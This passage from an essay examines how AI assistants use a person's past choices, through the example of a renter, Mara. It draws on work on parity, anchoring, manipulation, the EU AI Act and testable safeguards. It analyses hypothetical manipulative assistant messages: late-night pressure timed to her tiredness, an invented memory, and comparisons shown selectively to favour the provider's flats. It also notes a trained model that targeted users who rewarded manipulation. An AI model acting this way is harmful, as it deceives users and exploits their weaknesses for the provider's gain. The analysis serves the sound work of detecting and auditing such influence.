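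The best reply is to treat the March decision as evidence but not as binding. It may remind Mara of something she knew then and has since forgotten, and she can decide what to make of it. On this view, the assistant can fairly say "In March you paid €100 more", but not "this isn't like you", which assumes a settled self that may not exist. Designers also shouldn't treat greater consistency as a success in itself.

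People can, however, choose to give authority to an earlier decision. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage imagines a chief financial officer who tells an AI agent to flag any supplier renewal over 5%, then at 11 p.m. orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to the officer. Schrage writes in the sample instructions that the goal "is not perfect consistency with my past decisions". For important decisions, the agent asks what has changed: an assumption, the definition of success, a constraint or a trade-off.

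Schrage gives the earlier rule more weight because the officer made it after deliberation and away from temptation. By that standard, Mara's March lease deserves little weight, since she was only choosing a flat, not making a rule for the future. If she had told the assistant, "Don't let me give up a 20-minute saving for less than €80 a month," a firmer message in June would be reasonable. An assistant should therefore store the commitments its user has made separately from the patterns it has inferred.

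The objection is weaker in court, because people who appear before a judge can reasonably expect the judge to treat similar cases alike. The judge owes them that consistency even if he or she feels no loyalty to past rulings.

### Choices that no record can settle

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses options that are "on a par", an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when neither is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. Suppose Mara can't decide between a flat near her office and one near her sister. If the flats were equally good, a €10 discount on one would settle her choice. If she still can't decide after the discount, they may be on a par.

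According to Chang, people can respond to such a choice in two ways. They can commit, which means creating a new reason for an option by putting themselves behind some feature of it. For example, Mara might decide that she wants to be someone who is around for her family. People can also drift, which means choosing without taking a stand on anything.

When someone commits to an option or drifts into it, an assistant can't identify either response from their choices alone. Someone who commits to tennis over football will probably choose tennis again, as would someone who had always preferred it. Someone who drifts into tennis may choose football next time, as might someone who is indifferent. If Mara chose the flat near her sister one year and the flat near her office the next, a preference model might treat the change as noise. Villiger argues that mistakes like this restrict autonomy because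 they hide the fact that the decision was hers to make. He expects them to matter most for life-changing choices such as careers.

He suggests that an assistant flag possible parity when three conditions hold:

- the values at stake differ in kind and not only in amount,
- neither value wins across all the relevant considerations,
- the data fit several explanations equally well.

The last condition wouldn't narrow things down much, because several explanations fit almost any record, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Philosophers also disagree about whether parity exists. Some think hard choices are hard only because people lack information, in which case Mara should find out more about the flats. An assistant can tell her, "Your earlier choices don't settle this one," and help her put her reasons into words without resolving this dispute. Villiger thinks a reason in a chatbot's text can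 become a person's own if they recognise it as a reason and adopt it. Simply doing what the chatbot recommends wouldn't count as committing.

Parity is a good reason for an assistant to be restrained about big decisions, but it doesn't rule out comparing smaller ones. The difference between €100 and €60 for the same 20 minutes is mostly one of degree.

A person's past choices may also be no guide to an experience that changes them. Becoming a parent is the standard example, because people can't fully know in advance what it will be like and may want different things afterwards. If Mara had a child and began staying in every evening, her assistant could correctly point out that this conflicted with ten years of going out, but the observation wouldn't help her.

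### Whether to serve old ideals or new ones

Many people want help becoming more like the person they hope to be. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an adviser that has two models of its user, one as they are and one as they want to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between the two.

Suppose Mara said in January that she wanted to live near work so she would have time to paint in the evenings. When the assistant brings this up in June, she replies that it doesn't describe her. Lang gives three possible explanations for such a reply.

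| Explanation | What Mara might say | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | "I never cared much about painting." | The assistant keeps advising her from a bad description |
| Her ideals have changed | "I don't want that any more." | The assistant holds her to an ideal she has given up |
| She still wants to paint but is avoiding the effort | Either of the above | The assistant helps her excuse a lapse |

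Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An assistant can "drop anchor" and keep to the values Mara started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept each new description she gives. Keeping too firmly to her original values would stop her from changing, while accepting every new description would make the assistant useless whenever she was making excuses. The assistant may not be able to tell from her words whether she is changing or making excuses.

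His solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the assistant each give reasons for what they claim. A sudden, major change needs more explanation than a small one. Mara has to explain why the assistant should believe that her ideals have changed, but she doesn't have to defend the new ideal. The assistant can't veto her decision, but it can leave its model of her as it is until it has better evidence.

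Lang would normally favour the values that a person endorses after deliberation. He allows exceptions such as Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to help him. An assistant that held Huck to his stated values would have told him to turn Jim in.

Co-reasoning favours people who are good at explaining themselves, because the assistant may accept a ready excuse but doubt a real change that the person can't explain. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's integrity is evidence of weakness of will, but a person can also feel guilty after sensibly abandoning an ideal. The questions can also do harm. In the career trial, people who received more requests for a decision tended to end up with more doubts about their plans.

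The assistant can avoid some of this by keeping Mara's decision separate from its model of her preferences. She can turn down the flat without having to persuade the assistant, which can record her reason as unknown and stop raising the matter.

Lang also warns of what he calls the "Interference Problem", the risk that users will conform to a false description of themselves. He expects the risk to be highest for impressionable or isolated people who consult their assistant constantly. He thinks the assistant should by default give factual answers in the least biasing form available, and let users decide whether they want more influence.

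### Four messages and the meaning of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes this as the most influential view in the field, but warns against relying on secrecy alone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) instead uses four dimensions:

- Incentive: the behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training.
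- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. It need not think as a human does.
- Covertness: the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Imagine that Mara has just turned down the June flat, and that her assistant could send one of four messages.

- A routine comparison: the side-by-side message about March and June, ending with "Did anything change?" The assistant sends this whenever it finds a conflict of similar strength, whichever flat it favours.
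- A late-night warning: "You'll regret this. Take the flat tonight." The assistant sends it at 11 p.m. because it has learned that Mara gives in when she is tired.
- An invented memory: "You told me you would never turn down a shorter commute." Mara said no such thing.
- A selective comparison: This has the same words as the routine comparison, but the provider shows it only when it favours one of the provider's own flats.

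| Message | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine comparison | None, if nobody gains from a particular answer | To help her check her decision | Low | She loses a little time or reverses a good decision |
| Late-night warning | Present, if training rewards changed decisions | Present, because a prediction about her determines the timing | The pressure is obvious but the reason for the timing isn't | She signs a lease she would refuse in the morning |
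| Invented memory | Possibly none | Absent if the model made an ordinary error | High | She decides on the basis of something false |
| Selective comparison | Present, if the system earns reward from the provider's lettings | Present, if it plans which comparisons to show | High | She gets a one-sided view of her own record |

An assistant can manipulate someone without hiding anything. Suppose it sends a warning late at night and adds, "I'm sending this now because you give in when you're tired." The assistant has disclosed why it chose that time, but it is still exploiting a weakness.

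An assistant may invent a memory by accident, which is hard to call manipulation if the definition requires intent. Buijsman and colleagues mention another approach, under which carelessness can be enough. A provider that knew its assistant often invented memories and released it anyway would be responsible for more than an innocent mistake. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests looking at the designer's intentions, the product's purpose, or foreseeable harm.

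The selective comparison is the hardest for Mara to detect, because she could check every word and find nothing wrong. Suppose the assistant finds 20 equally strong conflicts in its users' decisions about flats, ten favouring the provider's flats and ten favouring a competitor's, and users change their minds three times in ten. If the assistant shows all 20, each company gains three tenants. If it shows only the ten that favour the provider, the provider gains three and the competitor gains none. A random choice of ten would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of producing that set. An auditor with a list of all 20 could therefore easily spot the bias, but users see only the messages the assistant sends them.

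### Looking for distortion in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, offers a way to look for harmful influence in what an assistant writes. Its screening criteria cover two relevant kinds of distortion. Reality distortion includes supporting unfounded beliefs, inventing facts, and making confident claims about things nobody can know, such as what another person is thinking. The criteria also cover users who accept these claims without scepticism. Value judgement distortion includes giving confident moral verdicts instead of helping users clarify their own values, and telling users what they should prioritise.

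By these criteria, the routine comparison to Mara would pass, because it consists of two facts and a question. The invented memory could count as reality distortion. A message telling her she ought to care more about her time could also count as value judgement distortion, even if it was meant kindly.

The selective comparison would also pass, since it is worded the same way as the routine one. Finding it requires a record of the conflicts that the assistant didn't mention. Reading conversations also can't show how someone would have decided without the assistant. Any one of the listed patterns is enough to send a conversation for review, so a flag is a reason to look more closely and doesn't prove that the user lost any autonomy.

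### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
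- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that these conditions must all be met, and they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The routine comparison is clearly allowed. The late-night warning and the invented memory are closer to what is banned, but a provider could still dispute whether the harm was significant.

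If saving 20 minutes is worth only €40 a month to Mara and the selective comparison leads her to pay €60 for it, she loses a net €240 over a year's lease. That matters to her, but a court might not call it significant harm. If the same thing happened to 10,000 renters, they would lose €2.4 million in total. The Act does mention harm to groups, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* stresses that small harms can build up over time. It would still be uncertain whether many modest losses amounted to significant harm.

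The word "purposefully" could also cause a dispute. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a proposal, recommends a definition of intent that separates accidents from a systematic pattern of influence. That would help with a system that learned to favour the provider's flats. The provider could truthfully say that no employee had told it to, but the pattern would be visible in the system's behaviour.

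The Act bans some of the worst cases but does not cover many smaller abuses, so a provider could comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still fall well short of respecting its users' autonomy.

### When employers and courts can see the record

A message that helps people think in private can affect them very differently when somebody else is watching. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioid painkillers might be addicted to them. It checks the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors are officially free to disagree with the system's advice, but those who prescribe more than it advises get labelled as overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution.

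The same could happen with Chen's predicted self. If only the judge sees that a ruling departs from the prediction, the judge can consider why. If a court president also sees it and counts departures in promotion decisions, the safe course for the judge is to rule as the model predicts, and the judge's past habits would become binding without ever having been passed into law.

Schrage sees a similar danger in the workplace, warning that without safeguards the system becomes a tool for controlling workers. He argues that employees should write their own instructions for their AI agents, and that employers should check only that the instructions exist, that the employee agreed to them, and that departures from them are visible. He also calls for rules on consent, on who owns the data, and on who may interpret and use it.

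Schrage's proposal leaves a gap, because an employer who can see an employee's departures can use them against the employee. By one of his measures, an executive who accepts 16 of 17 AI recommendations defers to the AI 94% of the time. Schrage points out that this executive could be an expert who relies on a good system or someone who has stopped paying attention. A manager who sees only the figure can't tell which, and may punish either. Consent does little to protect employees who could lose their jobs for refusing.

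Courts are a harder case because the public has a legitimate interest in whether judges are consistent. But a court can examine judges' official rulings without seeing the private notes in which they consider whether a ruling was wrong. Others could then check the decisions, and judges would still have somewhere to admit doubts.

An assistant's record of a person's preferences is also valuable to outsiders. Suppose saving 20 minutes is worth €80 a month to a user, Mara, and a landlord plans to charge €60 a month extra for a flat that saves her that time. She would gain €20 a month. A landlord who could see her preference model could charge €79 extra instead, leaving her with €1. A more accurate model could therefore cost her more if it leaked.

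Koralus thinks an assistant this closely involved in someone's reasoning needs enough privacy to protect freedom of thought, which he considers a higher standard than freedom of expression requires. Privacy also helps the assistant model its user accurately. If Mara suspects that a landlord or employer can read her answers, she won't tell the assistant that she turned down a flat because she may soon lose her job. Its model of her would then be wrong, and she would have good reason not to correct it.

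### Safeguards that can be tested

A provider can easily promise to respect autonomy. The promises in this table are specific enough for an outsider to check.

| Safeguard | A possible test | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flagging | Give the assistant pairs of cases that differ only in who owns the flat | It flags more conflicts when the provider would benefit |
| Visible evidence | Put a false reason into the records of volunteers who have agreed to such tests | They can't find the original record and correct it |
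| Equal ease of keeping a decision | Count the steps and follow-up messages after each reply | Keeping a decision takes longer or brings more questions |
| An off switch | Turn off the comments and continue using the other features | Comments continue, or unrelated features get worse |
| Private records | Create fictional renters who differ only in what they would pay to save time | Landlords or advertisers start treating them differently |

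An assistant that helps people choose a flat should apply the same standard for flagging inconsistencies whether the user accepts or rejects a flat, and regardless of who owns it. If it questions a user whenever she turns a flat down, but never when she takes an expensive one, it will push her towards spending more, even if the assistant earns no commission. The test cases should therefore include both acceptances and rejections that conflict equally strongly with the user's preferences.

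Visible evidence means that Mara can open the original March record, including the other flats available at the time and anything she said about her reasons. A summary isn't enough, because the error may be in the summary itself. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people will accept a false account of their own choice, so a provider shouldn't assume that users will notice mistakes just because they can see the records.

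Counting taps is a good first way to compare how easy it is to keep or change a decision, but it misses other forms of pressure. Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking whether decisions are stable by showing a small random sample of users other ways of looking at the same choice. Suppose 100 people change a decision after seeing a comparison, and the assistant then shows a random half of them the best case for their original choice. If 30 of those 50 switch back, compared with 5 of the other 50, many of the changes were not very stable. Ludwig and colleagues call the method imperfect, and a stable decision can still be a bad one.

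Mara should be able to turn off the comments and keep using the rest of the assistant. If turning them off also deleted saved searches, many people would leave the comments on whether or not they found them useful. She should also be able to stop the assistant from recording her choices, since it can keep building a model of her preferences without commenting on them.

Private records make the other safeguards harder to check, because an auditor looking for selective flagging needs to see the conflicts the assistant didn't mention. Fictional users partly solve this problem, because auditors can examine their complete records without reading anybody's private thoughts. But the fictional users need to be varied. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could single out the few users who rewarded manipulation, so an audit that used only careful, confident renters could miss the people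 who most need protection.
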